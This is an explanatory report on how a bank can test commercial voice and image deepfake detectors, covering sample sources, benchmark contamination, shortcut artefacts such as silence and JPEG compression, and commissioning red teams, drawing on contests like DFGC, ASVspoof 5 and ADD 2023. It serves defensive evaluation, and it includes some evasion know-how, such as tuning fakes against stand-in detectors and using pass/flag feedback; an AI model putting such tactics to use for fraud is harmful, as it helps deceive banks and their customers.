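There is good evidence that results on one set of data can predict results on another. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. They tested each model on new examples from the same source as its training data and on examples from a different source. Accuracy was usually lower on the second source, but the drop followed a regular pattern, and models that did better on the first source also did better on the second.

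For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday objects, a straight line fitted the two accuracies with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, when the second source was a newly collected version of the same set. For satellite images from later years, the R² was 0.984. The line fits best after each accuracy is converted to a position on a bell curve, so that 97% becomes 1.88 standard deviations. If the line's slope were 0.7, a product that scored 97% before the change would score about 91% after it, and one that scored 94% would score about 86%, so the bank would overestimate both but still buy the better one.

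This is a serious argument for Northmere's test, because the bank has to choose a product even if it cannot predict the miss rate. It is also the reason to expect that a detector that fails badly on five common tools will not do well on others. It is less certain how much the bank can rely on a small lead.

One reason for doubt is that the pattern does not hold for every change. Miller and colleagues also tested models that detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The images differed mainly in how the hospitals had stained and photographed the tissue. Changes in recording and transmission may affect voice detectors similarly, and the four ASVspoof 5 systems with nearly equal scores ranked in a different order on other collections.

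The models in these experiments were also mostly trained on the same data, while competing vendors use their own. When Miller and colleagues started from models already trained on other images, some results stayed on the line and others moved to a different one. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, the R² was 0.881 for these models and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. Two detectors trained on different data could lie on different lines, and the one that scores lower on the bank's test may then do better later.

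The relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on changed data can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained image classifiers on data with some wrong labels and a misleading clue, such as a colour that tended to go with the right answer. When few labels were wrong, accuracy on the original and changed data rose together, but when many were wrong, the models that did better on the original data did worse on the changed data. On satellite images, the reversal disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. A buyer rarely knows how clean a vendor's training data are, but it can at least check its own collection for such clues, such as silence at the start of only the genuine calls.

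The argument is weakest against attackers who respond to the product. Miller and colleagues explain the straight line with a mathematical model in which the data shift in a random direction. When data have very many features, a random direction is unlikely to line up with any particular classifier's weaknesses, so the shift affects all classifiers in much the same way. But if an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction, classifiers with similar accuracy before the shift can differ widely after it. A fraudster who tries 20 tools on product A is searching for a direction that exploits product A's weaknesses, even if he knows nothing about how it works.

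## Choosing where the test samples come from

A fraudster can try dozens of tools to find one that defeats product A, and Northmere has tested it against five. The bank can widen its test with fakes from its own fraud records, vendors, the internet and public benchmarks. Each source leaves out some attacks, and mixing sources carelessly can let a detector score well without detecting fakery.

### Attacks that somebody noticed

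Fraud records are the only source of fakes that criminals aimed at Northmere's customers, but they contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose fraudsters made 200 calls last year, 100 with tool X and 100 with tool Y, and staff noticed 60 of the calls from X and 5 of those from Y. If product A misses 5% of the fakes from X and 50% of those from Y, its expected miss rate is 8.5% on the 65 recorded calls but 27.5% on all 200.

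The bank can reduce this bias by retrieving the calls that authorised disputed transfers, including calls that nobody found suspicious at the time. This adds fakes that succeeded, but the labels on these calls are less certain, because the caller may have been a human impersonator or the customer. If an older detector found most of the fakes in the bank's records, a test built from them will also favour new products that work in a similar way.

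### Fakes that staff can make

When staff make the fakes, the labels are certain, but staff can use only the tools they know and may lawfully use, and only the voices they may clone. Northmere has thousands of recordings of its customers, who never agreed to let the bank clone their voices. *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (2026) criticises earlier deepfake collections for scraping material without the consent of the people in it, and builds its own fakes from consenting participants. The bank could ask employees to volunteer, but then all the fakes would have employees' voices and all the genuine calls would have customers' voices.

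*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Microsoft researchers built for telephone banking, which avoids some of these problems. In it, 80 people in several parts of the world talked to call-centre agents, playing both honest customers and fraudsters. They had scripts but otherwise improvised, and they chose their own speech tools. The calls produced 1,143 genuine and 1,120 fake segments, made with ten tools and at least 16 types of phone. Letting outsiders choose the tools makes the test less dependent on what the bank's staff have heard of, although ten is still a small number. Having the same group play both roles makes it harder for a detector to tell genuine files from fake ones by voice or handset.

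The test also showed that detection depends on how a fake enters the phone. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the system that Delgado and colleagues preferred overall caught 88.2% of the fakes that callers fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those they played through a loudspeaker. Northmere should therefore use both methods and report the results separately.

### Samples from vendors

A vendor usually knows how its product performs on the samples it supplies, so it can pick flattering ones without doing anything dishonest. The choice of samples can change the score a lot. BitMind, which sells a detector, published its results on many public datasets in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. The AUC of its image model ranged from 0.674 on face images from the DFDC to 0.9999 on the GenImage benchmark.

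Vendor samples become more useful if the bank collects them from every bidder and scores each product only on its rivals' files. Each vendor then has a reason to supply fakes that the others miss. The miss rates would probably be higher than in ordinary use, but the results could reveal weaknesses that no vendor would disclose about its own product. The bank would need proof of how each file was made, because a vendor could also lower its rivals' scores by mislabeling a file.

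### Material found online

Many fakes online were made by strangers with tools that the bank's staff may never have heard of, but it is hard to know which files are fake. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, Chandra and colleagues left out every file that their labellers could not classify as real or fake. The team's leader then rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% of those for video, 7.9% for audio and 9% for images. Most disagreements were about whether the file could be labelled. Only 2.1% of the videos, 0.6% of the audio files and none of the images changed between real and fake.

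These are low rates, but a bank needs very accurate labels to measure false alarms. If 2% of the files labelled genuine are really fake, a perfect detector will appear to have a false alarm rate of 2%, twice what Northmere wants. Leaving out the doubtful files makes the test less realistic, because a detector in a call centre has to score every call, including the ones that experts could not classify.

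Online collections also depend on what people choose to share, so they are more likely to include a politician's faked speech, which spreads quickly, than a recording of a fraudster talking to a bank, which rarely leaves the bank. Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains only files that somebody found suspicious, so it leaves out fakes that deceived everybody, just as the bank's fraud records do.

### MNW, a benchmark with many generators

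Public benchmarks are the easiest way to add generators to a test collection. The MNW benchmark, launched in July 2025 by Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights organisation WITNESS, covers an unusually large number. In *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argue that a good evaluation needs a few samples from as many generators as possible, rather than millions from a few. This fits the earlier calculation that the number of generators matters more than the number of files. The launch version contained the following fakes.

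| Medium | Generators | Files from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 43 | 250 | 10,750 |
| Fully generated video | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| Deepfake video of people speaking | 14 | 10 | 140 |
| Speech | 40 | 250, plus three altered copies of each | 40,000 |

There are also 250 images altered to fool detectors, and a set of real cases that journalists and fact-checkers had sent to WITNESS.

Roca and colleagues kept the numbers small for practical reasons. A small set is less useful for training a detector, and it lets the team include services that work only through a web page, where somebody has to make each file by hand. Ten clips can show that a detector fails completely on a generator, but they are too few to measure the detector's miss rate well.

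The speech files suit a bank less well than you would expect from their number. Half are shorter than 2.6 seconds, and their words come from a standard collection of read sentences. The altered copies have artificial noise, background sounds or a changed speed, but none has passed through a phone line. Nine of the 40 methods date from 2025, seven date from 2024, and five are versions of Tacotron, which dates from 2017. The launch list does not include ElevenLabs, Play.ht or OpenAI's voice engine, commercial services that Delgado and colleagues used to clone voices for their training data.

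Nearly all the files in MNW are fakes, so the bank can use MNW to measure a miss rate but not a reliable false alarm rate, EER or AUC. For those, the bank would have to add its own genuine recordings, which would differ from MNW's files in many ways unrelated to fakery. The cases from WITNESS include some that are probably authentic. Experts labelled each case "likely-manipulated", "likely-authentic" or, when problems such as low quality or heavy compression kept them from reaching a conclusion, "inconsistent". A buyer can't calculate error rates on the inconsistent cases, but could use files like them to see how often a product gives a confident verdict where experts would not.

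The team updates MNW each spring and fall, according to a daily.dev summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article. A new voice-cloning tool could therefore be missing from the benchmark for about six months. According to Microsoft's page for the benchmark, the latest update was in spring 2026, and the team has tried to document when each generator came out.

### Why MNW's creators tell buyers not to use it

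The launch paper for the MNW benchmark advises prospective buyers not to evaluate commercial detectors on it, because its creators cannot stop vendors from training on it. The journal version, *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2026), keeps that advice. The benchmark's terms forbid training and commercial use, so a bank should check whether a procurement test counts as commercial.

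Terms of use give little protection once the files are public. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, hosts a copy called *MNW Benchmark Dataset*, which anyone can download after accepting its conditions and sharing contact details. The copy lists the label and generator for each of 15,250 images, which is the information a developer would need to train on them.

If a vendor trains a detector on the benchmark's files, the detector may memorise them, and its score will then overstate its performance even on other fakes from the same tools. If the vendor trains it on different files from the same tools, the higher score reflects a real improvement, but that improvement may not extend to other tools. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell either case from a detector that works well on everything.

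Northmere must therefore choose between a public collection that covers many generators but is available to vendors, and a private one that vendors cannot see but that covers few. If product A passed on 40 randomly chosen generators instead of five, the upper limit on the share of generators that defeat it would fall from 45% to about 7%. But the 7% limit would not apply to new generators if the vendor had trained on those 40.

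### Combining public and private samples

The cheapest combination is to use MNW's list of generators but not its files. Northmere's staff can pick 20 of the 40 speech methods, add the missing commercial services, and make new fakes with volunteers' voices on the bank's own lines. The vendors may have trained on the same tools, but they cannot have memorised the new files. The bank can also use the release dates to choose some tools that came out after a vendor last trained its product.

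Several banks could pool their collections. Ten banks with five tools each would have up to 50 tools, though probably fewer because many of their choices would overlap. Pooling would also bring in a wider range of staff, scripts and phone systems. But each additional member makes a leak more likely, and a leaked collection is no better protected than a public one.

The bank can still use a public benchmark as a first filter if the benchmark's terms allow it. A good result only qualifies a product for the private test, but a bad result is grounds for suspicion, since the vendor could have trained on those files. The bank can also use public files to look for memorisation. If a product misses 2 of 100 public fakes but 20 of 100 new ones from the same generators, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, and the vendor may have trained on the public files. Before concluding this, the bank should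 pass both sets through the same phone line and use similar voices and scripts, because differences in any of these could also cause the gap.

The competition that supplies BitMind's detectors similarly combines sources, scoring each entry on public benchmarks, a private collection and newly generated media. For its tests on public face videos, BitMind searched its own training data for near-duplicates of the test clips and excluded every clip that matched. A buyer can ask any vendor for such a search but cannot easily verify the result, because only the vendor has the training data.

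A buyer who tests with new files has to take less on trust, because a detector cannot have trained on a file that did not yet exist. BitMind tested the April 2026 version of its detector on fakes that people generated more than two months later. At a fixed threshold, the detector caught 92.3% of the images and 80.0% of the videos. This is good evidence that it had not memorised those fakes, but weaker evidence of how it performs on new generators, because many of the files may have come from tools whose output was already in the training data. The test also contained no genuine media, so the false alarm rate has to come from another source.

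### How compression gave the answer away in GenImage

If a buyer combines sources so that all the genuine files come from one place and all the fakes from another, a detector can use any difference between the two places as a shortcut, as happened with the silences in ASVspoof 2019. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, warns that machine learning will exploit flaws of this kind, which makes test results too optimistic.

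GenImage, a large public benchmark for AI-generated pictures, uses different file formats for its genuine and fake pictures. The genuine pictures are JPEG photographs, and JPEG compression discards some detail to save space, leaving slight traces. The fakes come from eight generators and are stored as PNG files, which lose no detail. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) suspected that detectors trained on GenImage were partly recognising JPEG compression.

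They first compressed the fakes in the test data. At a JPEG quality of 95, which causes little visible damage, the detectors' average accuracy was 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Nearly all the errors were fakes that the detectors now accepted as genuine. Compression might also have destroyed real traces of the generators, so this test alone could not show why the detectors failed.

The next experiment ruled out that explanation by using genuine photographs of faces that had never undergone JPEG compression. A detector correctly classified 80.5% of them before compression, 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and 100% after compression at quality 60. These photographs had no generator's traces for compression to remove, so the detector must have been treating the compression itself as a sign that a picture was genuine.

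Image size was another clue, because the photographs come in many sizes while each generator produces squares of one fixed size. Detectors made more errors on genuine photographs that were close in size to the fakes they had trained on.

Grommelt and colleagues then trained detectors on photographs and fakes with the same JPEG quality, similar sizes and matching subjects. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of detector and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. But accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images were tested on images from Wukong. Both generators produce images of the same size, so the earlier detectors had probably relied partly on size to identify Wukong's images.

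BitMind's image model reached an AUC of 0.9999 on GenImage. The model may well be excellent at detecting images from the generators in that benchmark, but that score alone cannot show how much of the result comes from file format.

### Why shortcuts matter to a buyer who trains nothing

Northmere's vendors often train their detectors on public data with known shortcuts. A detector that relies on a shortcut will score too high if the bank's collection contains the same one, and too low if it contains the opposite one. In ASVspoof 2019, for example, the genuine recordings have longer silences, so a detector trained on that dataset could learn to treat silence as a sign that a recording is genuine. That rule would mislead it on FakeAVCeleb, a well-known video dataset in which *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) found extra silence at the start of the fakes.

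Whether a detector should use one of these differences depends on how easily an attacker can remove it. If fraudsters' calls really do start abruptly, that could help a detector in practice, but an attacker can easily add silence. King gives the similar example of a detector that checked for the small pops that human breath makes on a microphone, which an attacker could defeat by adding pops to the fake. The traces that a vocoder leaves throughout the speech are harder to remove.

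### Checks a buyer can run

The simplest check is whether anything other than the content separates the fakes from the genuine files. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) did this for ASVspoof 2019 with a model that received only the length of the silence. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) reports that such a model does well above chance. Northmere can run a similar check in a spreadsheet by pairing every fake call with every genuine one and calculating the percentage of pairs in which the fake has the shorter opening silence. A result near 50% is harmless, while one near 90% or 10% means that the length of the opening silence alone could separate most of the files.

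The bank should repeat this for total length, loudness, background noise, sampling rate and the highest frequency present. It should also look for stretches where every audio sample is exactly zero. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that some speech generators produce these stretches, whereas real recordings contain faint room noise.

File names do not always show how a file has been compressed. One of the image datasets that Grommelt and colleagues reviewed stores its photographs as PNG files, but most were previously JPEGs and still carry traces of that compression. Compressing everything once more does not remove the difference, because the photographs have then been compressed twice and the fakes only once. It is better to give real and fake files the same history from the start. For Northmere, that means recording the fakes with the system that records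 its customers' calls, rather than converting them afterwards.

Another check is to change one property of the files and score them again at the same threshold. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, added four seconds of silence to the end of each fake in ASVspoof 2019. This leaves the speech unchanged, so a large effect suggests that the detector relied on the silence. They measured a detection cost similar to the DCF, where lower is better.

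| Detector's training | Cost on original files | Cost with added silence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary added noise | 0.004 | about 0.18 |
| Trimmed silences and other alterations | 0.203 | about 0.28 |

On the original files, the first detector's cost was about a fiftieth of the second's. With the added silence, it was still lower, but more than half of the second's. A buyer who tested only on the original files would have greatly overestimated the first detector's advantage. Adding silence at the start had an even larger effect, but these detectors process only about four seconds of audio, so they may have received almost no speech. Northmere should therefore add one second of silence rather than four.

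Rubio and colleagues also found that more training data did not solve the problem when the new data had the same flaw. A detector trained on both the 2019 data and ASVspoof 5 still performed much worse when the researchers added silence. A vendor's claim to have trained on many datasets therefore does not replace the check.

The bank can also record volunteers speaking normally and play those recordings into the phone with the equipment it used for the fakes. If a product flags these recordings much more often than ordinary calls, it is reacting to the playback. Delgado and colleagues took a similar precaution in part of their training data by feeding 5,965 genuine recordings into phone calls along with the fakes. But they played only fakes through the loudspeaker, so a detector could have learned to treat loudspeaker sound as a sign of fakery. That would catch some fraudsters, but not those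 who feed fake speech directly into the phone.

The bank cannot control the file history of online images, but it can divide the genuine pictures by format and compare the results. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) did this with compressed and uncompressed photographs, and some existing detectors behaved differently on the two. If a product's false alarm rate is 1% on JPEGs and 20% on PNGs, its overall rate depends mostly on how many of each the bank collected.

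These checks find only the differences that somebody thinks to look for. Using several sources for both genuine and fake files gives some protection against the differences they miss, because a clue that separates genuine from fake files in one source is less likely to do so in all of them. The bank should report results for each source separately, since each has its own gaps.

| Source | Blind spot | Remedy |
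|---|---|---|
| The bank's fraud records | Attacks that nobody noticed | Start from disputed transfers and retrieve the calls |
| Fakes made by staff | Tools that staff don't know or may not use; one way of preparing files | Let outside volunteers choose tools and play both roles; pool collections with other banks |
| Vendor samples | Fakes that the vendor's own product misses | Score each product only on its rivals' samples, with proof of origin |
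| Public benchmarks | Performance on material the vendor has not trained on | Use the list of generators to make new, private files; count only poor scores as evidence |
| Material found online | Fakes that deceived everybody or stayed private; files that nobody could label | Trace files to their origin; report doubtful ones separately; take false alarm rates from the bank's own calls |

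## Commissioning attacks from people who try to defeat the detector

Among the suppliers of those samples, only rival vendors gain when one gets past product A. Fraudsters also gain from beating a detector. A red team is a group that attacks a system so that its owner can find the weaknesses before criminals use them, and Northmere can pay one to give it an incentive like the fraudsters'. The bank then learns how much work it takes to beat the detector, which a miss rate does not measure.

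### From a miss rate to the cost of a success

A miss rate describes a fixed set of fakes, but a red team can choose its next fake after seeing what happened to the last one. Suppose a team gets none of its first 160 fakes past product A, then finds a method that works and makes 40 more, of which 36 pass. The miss rate over all 200 fakes is 18%. If the team made another 200 fakes with the same method and success rate, the overall miss rate would rise to 54%, although the detector had not changed. The time the team took to find the method, say 60 hours, is a more useful result.

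With that figure, the bank can estimate whether an attack would be profitable. Its earlier estimate of a fraudster's search costs, about $830, assumed that 6% of tools defeat product A, whereas a red team measures the search directly. At $50 an hour, 60 hours cost $3,000, which a fraudster could recover with one large transfer. The estimate is rough because specialists may work much faster than ordinary fraudsters, but a fraudster may also be able to buy a method from whoever found it.

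### Who could make the attacks

| Supplier | Skill | Independence | Incentive | Cost | Legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's staff | Know the call centre, but may know little about voice cloning | Independent of the vendor, but may favour a product their managers like | None unless the bank offers a reward | Working time | Consent for every cloned voice |
| The vendor | Knows the detector best | None | Gains if the attacks fail | Often low for the bank | Consent, and limits on sharing the bank's recordings |
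| A contracted red team | Varies widely | Good if the bank chooses and pays it | Depends on how the bank pays | A fee, plus the bank's supervision | Consent, and written permission from the bank and vendor |
| An open competition | Widest range | Good, though vendors may enter | Prizes and reputation | Prizes, rules, judging and secure systems | As for a red team, but entrants are harder to supervise |

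The vendor's engineers may find weaknesses that nobody else would, so the bank should ask for their results. But if they report no successful attack, the bank learns little, since their employer wants that result. A contracted team avoids this conflict of interest, and Northmere's staff can tell it how calls normally go.

Buyers have little published information to help them judge a quote. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six exercises in which organisations attacked generative AI models, and found complete costs for none of them. Effort varied widely, with crowdworkers spending about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and two of the exercises lasting six or seven months before the model's release.

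None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside teams often lack the power to block one. A buyer is better placed because it can hire outsiders and then refuse to buy the product. It should decide before the exercise which result would make it refuse.

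The law limits what all four suppliers can do. The *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2025), which sets the rules for an open contest on fake speech, requires entrants to follow local data protection law and to disclose weaknesses promptly and responsibly. The organisers do not condone hacking, unauthorised access or malicious fakes. Northmere's contract should have similar terms and should specify who keeps the successful fakes, since a leaked collection would help fraudsters.

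Some fakes may be illegal to make or commission, even for a test. *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, published by the UK Government on 5 February 2026, announced that a ban on creating or requesting intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent would take effect the next day. An online platform could therefore break the law by commissioning such images to test a detector.

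### The DeepFake Game Competition

*DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that scored makers of face-swap videos and makers of detectors against each other. The organisers filmed 40 consenting, paid people and asked teams to swap the faces of matched pairs. Over three rounds, 11 teams, including the organisers, made 35 sets of 80 clips. The three best teams in each round won money.

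A clip could earn 35 points. Five people rated it on qualities such as realism and mouth movement, for up to 25 points in total. The other ten depended on the three leading detectors, each of which gave the clip a score from 0 (real) to 1 (fake):

anti-detection score = 10 × (1 − average detector score).

In the final round, the anti-detection scores ranged from 0.7 to 5.1. Here are five of the 16 entries.

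| Entry | Face-swap tool | Realism, out of 5 | Anti-detection, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| chinatelecom_cv | SimSwap, modified | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| JoyFang | DeepFaceLab | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Organisers | DeepFaceLab | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| wany | DeepFaceLab | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| winterfell | SimSwap | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Three of these entries used DeepFaceLab on the same footage, yet one scored about twice as high against the detectors as the other two. The maker's skill therefore mattered as well as the tool. Northmere's five-tool test shows how product A handles fakes that the bank's staff made with those tools, and a more skilled user might get better results from the same software.

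People's ratings of realism were a poor guide to these differences. Raters found JoyFang's and wany's clips almost equally realistic, but the detectors scored them differently. Across the final round, realism and anti-detection scores correlated at only about 0.6. If the bank's staff pick the most convincing clones for a test, they may miss the ones that are hardest to detect.

Rewarding only evasion is the opposite mistake. One entry in the second round had an anti-detection score of 7.5, the second highest, but a realism score of 1.8. Northmere should therefore pay only for fakes that would also convince an agent and pass its voice check.

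The organisers used DeepFaceLab for their own entries in all three rounds, and their anti-detection scores were 2.5, 5.8 and 2.6. Contestants' scores also rose in the second round and fell in the third. Peng and colleagues warn against comparing scores between rounds, because both the footage and the detectors changed. If Northmere repeats a red-team exercise, it should include some fakes made by the same method each time, so that it can tell a more skilful team from an easier test.

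The winning detector missed 21.4% of the contest fakes in the organisers' private test, but 25.1% of a separate group of fakes from consumer apps and YouTube. The third-placed detector also did better on the contest material, with an AUC of 0.911 compared with 0.746 on the other group. The other group mostly showed scenes from films and television, so the makers' skill is only one possible reason for the difference. Still, the results suggest that a bank should use both a red team and a varied collection.

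The teams that made clips for the contest also had few chances to learn from their failures. Each team could submit two sets of clips per round, and the organisers scored them after the round closed. A fraudster who phones the bank every day gets feedback much more often.

### Practising on a stand-in detector

ASVspoof 5 gave its attack makers detectors to practise on. *Inviting Audio Data Contributors (VC/TTS Researchers) for the ASVspoof5 Challenge* (Sahidullah, 2023) was addressed to people who were skilled at making synthetic speech and worried about its misuse, and it did not mention payment. The volunteers the organisers thank came from universities and research institutes.

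According to the 2024 summary, *ASVspoof 5*, one group of volunteers built speech generators, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the output. Another group cloned voices, tested them against the stand-ins, and adjusted its generators. It then used the adjusted generators to clone new voices for the development and evaluation sets. The stand-ins had not trained on these later attacks, just as a product on sale has not trained on generators released after it.

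The database paper, *ASVspoof 5*, adds that tuning against the stand-ins was optional, so the attacks differ in how much effort went into beating a detector. Attackers had about ten seconds of the victim's speech from the same recording session, about 30 seconds from elsewhere, or about 20 minutes from several sources. A bank can set similar limits for its red team. Building the whole database took members of 18 teams two and a half years, far longer than a bank could wait before a purchase. For ethical reasons, the organisers released the speech but share the protocols for generating attacks only on request.

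Two of the stand-in designs, AASIST and RawNet2, were also the contest's baselines, which did worse than most entries. The tuning may have hurt the baselines in particular, because the volunteers had practised on detectors with the same designs. But the organisers suggest two other causes, lower-quality recordings and more advanced generators, and the results do not separate their effects from that of the tuning.

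A Chinese-language contest tested more directly whether fakes that fool a stand-in detector also fool other detectors. *ADD 2023* (Yi, Tao and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 teams that made fake speech and 49 entries from teams that built detectors. For the second of two rounds, the organisers released their own detector as a target because they wanted the speech makers to adapt their methods (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *ADD 2023*). The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts on fakes from the three highest-ranked teams in that round.

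| Team | Released detector | Contestants' detectors |
|---|---|---|
| A01 | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| A02 | 77.1% | 27.8% |
| A03 | 23.5% | 51.6% |

A02 fooled the released detector far more often than anyone else, but came eighth in that round against the contestants' detectors. A03 did best against the contestants' detectors and much less well against the released one. A red team that practises on a free detector may therefore learn to beat only that detector. If Northmere wants to know how hard product A is to beat, the team must be able to attack product A itself.

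These percentages would probably be lower against good commercial products. Only 11 of the 49 contest detectors had a combined EER below 30%, and the organisers counted errors at each detector's EER threshold, so the weak ones let many fakes through. The makers' overall average of 27% is too low, though, because it includes four teams with a zero in at least one round. They probably submitted nothing in those rounds, and without these teams the average is about 33%.

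### The Home Office's live event

The UK Home Office has also tested detection in a live exercise, held in January 2026 as part of a programme of benchmark tests, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Participants in an earlier edition in 2024 worked with a platform of about two million files, according to Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new deepfake detection challenge*.

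The live event lasted four days and had more than 350 participants, including Interpol and large technology companies. Teams had to identify real, fake and partly manipulated media in scenarios such as impersonation, election security and forged documents. According to a UK Government case study, the event helped to assess British and foreign suppliers. The government plans to follow the event with a framework for evaluating detectors.

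The government's accounts of the event contain no scores, so a buyer cannot use them to compare products. They describe teams that looked for fakes but do not mention anyone who was rewarded for making fakes that got past a detector. A bank could still borrow the idea of realistic scenarios under time pressure, which test how well staff use a detector as well as how well the detector works.

### What the bank has to specify

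A red team's failure to defeat product A is hard to interpret unless the bank knows what the team could do. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for planning and reporting an exercise includes whether the team's resources realistically match the adversary's. Suppose Northmere commissions two exercises, a blind test and a test with feedback.

| | Blind test | Test with feedback |
|---|---|---|
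| Attackers | One contractor | Ten teams working separately |
| Knowledge of product A | Its name | Its name and public documentation |
| Access | None; the bank plays the files | Calls to a test line that uses product A |
| Speech from each victim | 30 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Attempts | 50, delivered together | 5,000, or 500 per team |
| Feedback | None | "Passed" or "flagged" after each call |
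| Budget | Three days | Four weeks per team |
| Stopping rule | After 50 attempts | After a success or 500 attempts |
| Successes | 0 | 0 |

In both tests, an attempt is one fake. The bank must define a success more strictly than one fake getting through, because a detector that misses 3% of ordinary fakes would let through about 150 of 5,000 even if the attacker had no skill. When a fake passes, Northmere asks the team to make 20 more in the same way, and counts a success if at least ten of them both pass and convince an agent. A method whose fakes get past the detector only 3% of the time would almost never meet this standard.

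The contract also has to set a stopping rule. If the team may stop when it likes, the bank cannot tell whether the team ran out of ideas or lost interest. Stopping at the first success gives a clear measure of effort but may leave other weaknesses undiscovered. If the bank wants the team to continue after a success, it should pay for each different method rather than each fake, or the team will have a reason to repeat whatever worked first.

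Some teams may reach their limit without succeeding. Suppose that, in another exercise with a limit of 2,000 attempts per team, three of five teams succeed after 40, 300 and 1,200 attempts and the other two fail. The successful teams average 513 attempts, but that figure makes the detector look too easy to beat because it leaves out the teams that failed. The median across all five teams is 1,200, however many more attempts the other two would have needed. The bank should report hours and money in the same way.

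### What 50 and 5,000 failed attempts show

If the contractor in the blind test picked a different method at random for each attempt, Northmere can use the earlier formula for generators. With no successes in 50 attempts, the formula gives a 95% upper limit of 5.8% on the chance that a blind attempt of this kind succeeds. At that limit, an attacker who makes ten such attempts would have a 45% chance of at least one success.

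The same formula would give a limit of 0.06% for 5,000 attempts, but it doesn't apply here because it treats attempts as independent, and a team with feedback bases each attempt on the earlier ones. For example, a combination lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so 50 random guesses have only a 0.5% chance of opening it. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, 40 guesses are always enough. Seeing 50 random guesses fail would therefore tell someone almost nothing about how long a lock that clicks would hold.

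In the test with feedback, each team's whole search is one independent unit, and Northmere observed ten searches. The upper limit is therefore 26%, as it was for ten generators. The bank can claim that at most about a quarter of comparable teams would defeat product A within 500 attempts, if they received only a verdict after each call. This limit is higher than the one from the blind test, but it applies to a much more dangerous attacker, so the two percentages are not comparable.

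If a single team had made all 5,000 attempts, the upper limit on the share of such teams that would succeed would be 95%. The formula does not account for how hard the team worked, so one long failure is still some evidence that the detector is not easy to beat. But the bank would not know whether another team would have failed too. To bring the limit down to about 6%, Northmere would need 50 separate teams to fail, which few buyers could afford. A red team is therefore much better at finding weaknesses than at showing that there are none.

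An attempt in the test may also take less time and carry less risk than one in real life. At five minutes each, 5,000 calls to the bank would take a fraudster 417 hours, and the bank might block the accounts he used. But if he can get his own copy of product A or a trial account, he can test fakes without phoning the bank, and he may see a score as well as a verdict. Northmere should ask the vendor who can get such access and what they would see, and give at least some of its teams the same access.

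### Why a red team may find nothing

The attackers in any exercise are a sample, and their skills affect the result. Eight teams besides the organisers took part in the final round of the DeepFake Game Competition, and only two made a set of clips that the three detectors, on average, rated as more likely real than fake. A bank that hired one of the eight at random would have had a 75% chance of picking a team that did not manage this. If it had hired three at random, it would still have had a 36% chance of missing both successful teams.

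Time limits also affect what a team looks for. Feffer and colleagues found that some evaluators with little time kept attacking the same kind of weakness because it gave quick results, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. These findings come from tests of generative models, but a team that must report on product A within a week has the same reason to start with quick attacks.

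A large number of attempts does not prove much effort either. A program can make 5,000 nearly identical fakes overnight, while a skilled person might learn more from 50 carefully chosen ones. The bank should therefore ask for a log of the methods the team tried, the hours it spent and the ideas it abandoned.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice is too narrow because most efforts concentrate on technical weaknesses in models, and that red teaming is only a small part of what security requires. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work, and says that red teams should imitate real attacks on the whole system. For Northmere, that includes the agents and the rules for approving a transfer. Even if no red team can get a fake past product A, fraudsters may succeed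 when an agent ignores an alarm.

Good evidence also supports the practice. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, red teams exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. A confirmed success against product A would be strong evidence of a weakness, because the bank can replay the fakes and does not have to assume that the team resembles future fraudsters. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only under that assumption, and that evidence goes out of date as new generators appear.

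A team's failure to defeat product A is not always evidence that the product is strong. To check, Northmere can also give the team a detector with a weakness the bank already knows about, such as an old version of product A, without saying which is which. If the team cannot defeat the weak detector either, its failure against product A may only reflect a lack of skill or effort.

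## Running the test and repeating it after purchase

A red team's result applies only to the version of product A that the team attacked, and a miss rate has the same limit. A vendor that runs its detector as a cloud service can replace the model overnight without the customer noticing. Northmere therefore needs to fix the version and follow a set procedure:

1. Agree on a product version and a freeze date, after which the vendor may not change that version.
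2. Set the threshold on calls that play no other part in the test.
3. Score the test files once.
4. Report the miss rate for each generator separately.
5. Test the frozen version again on generators released after the freeze date.

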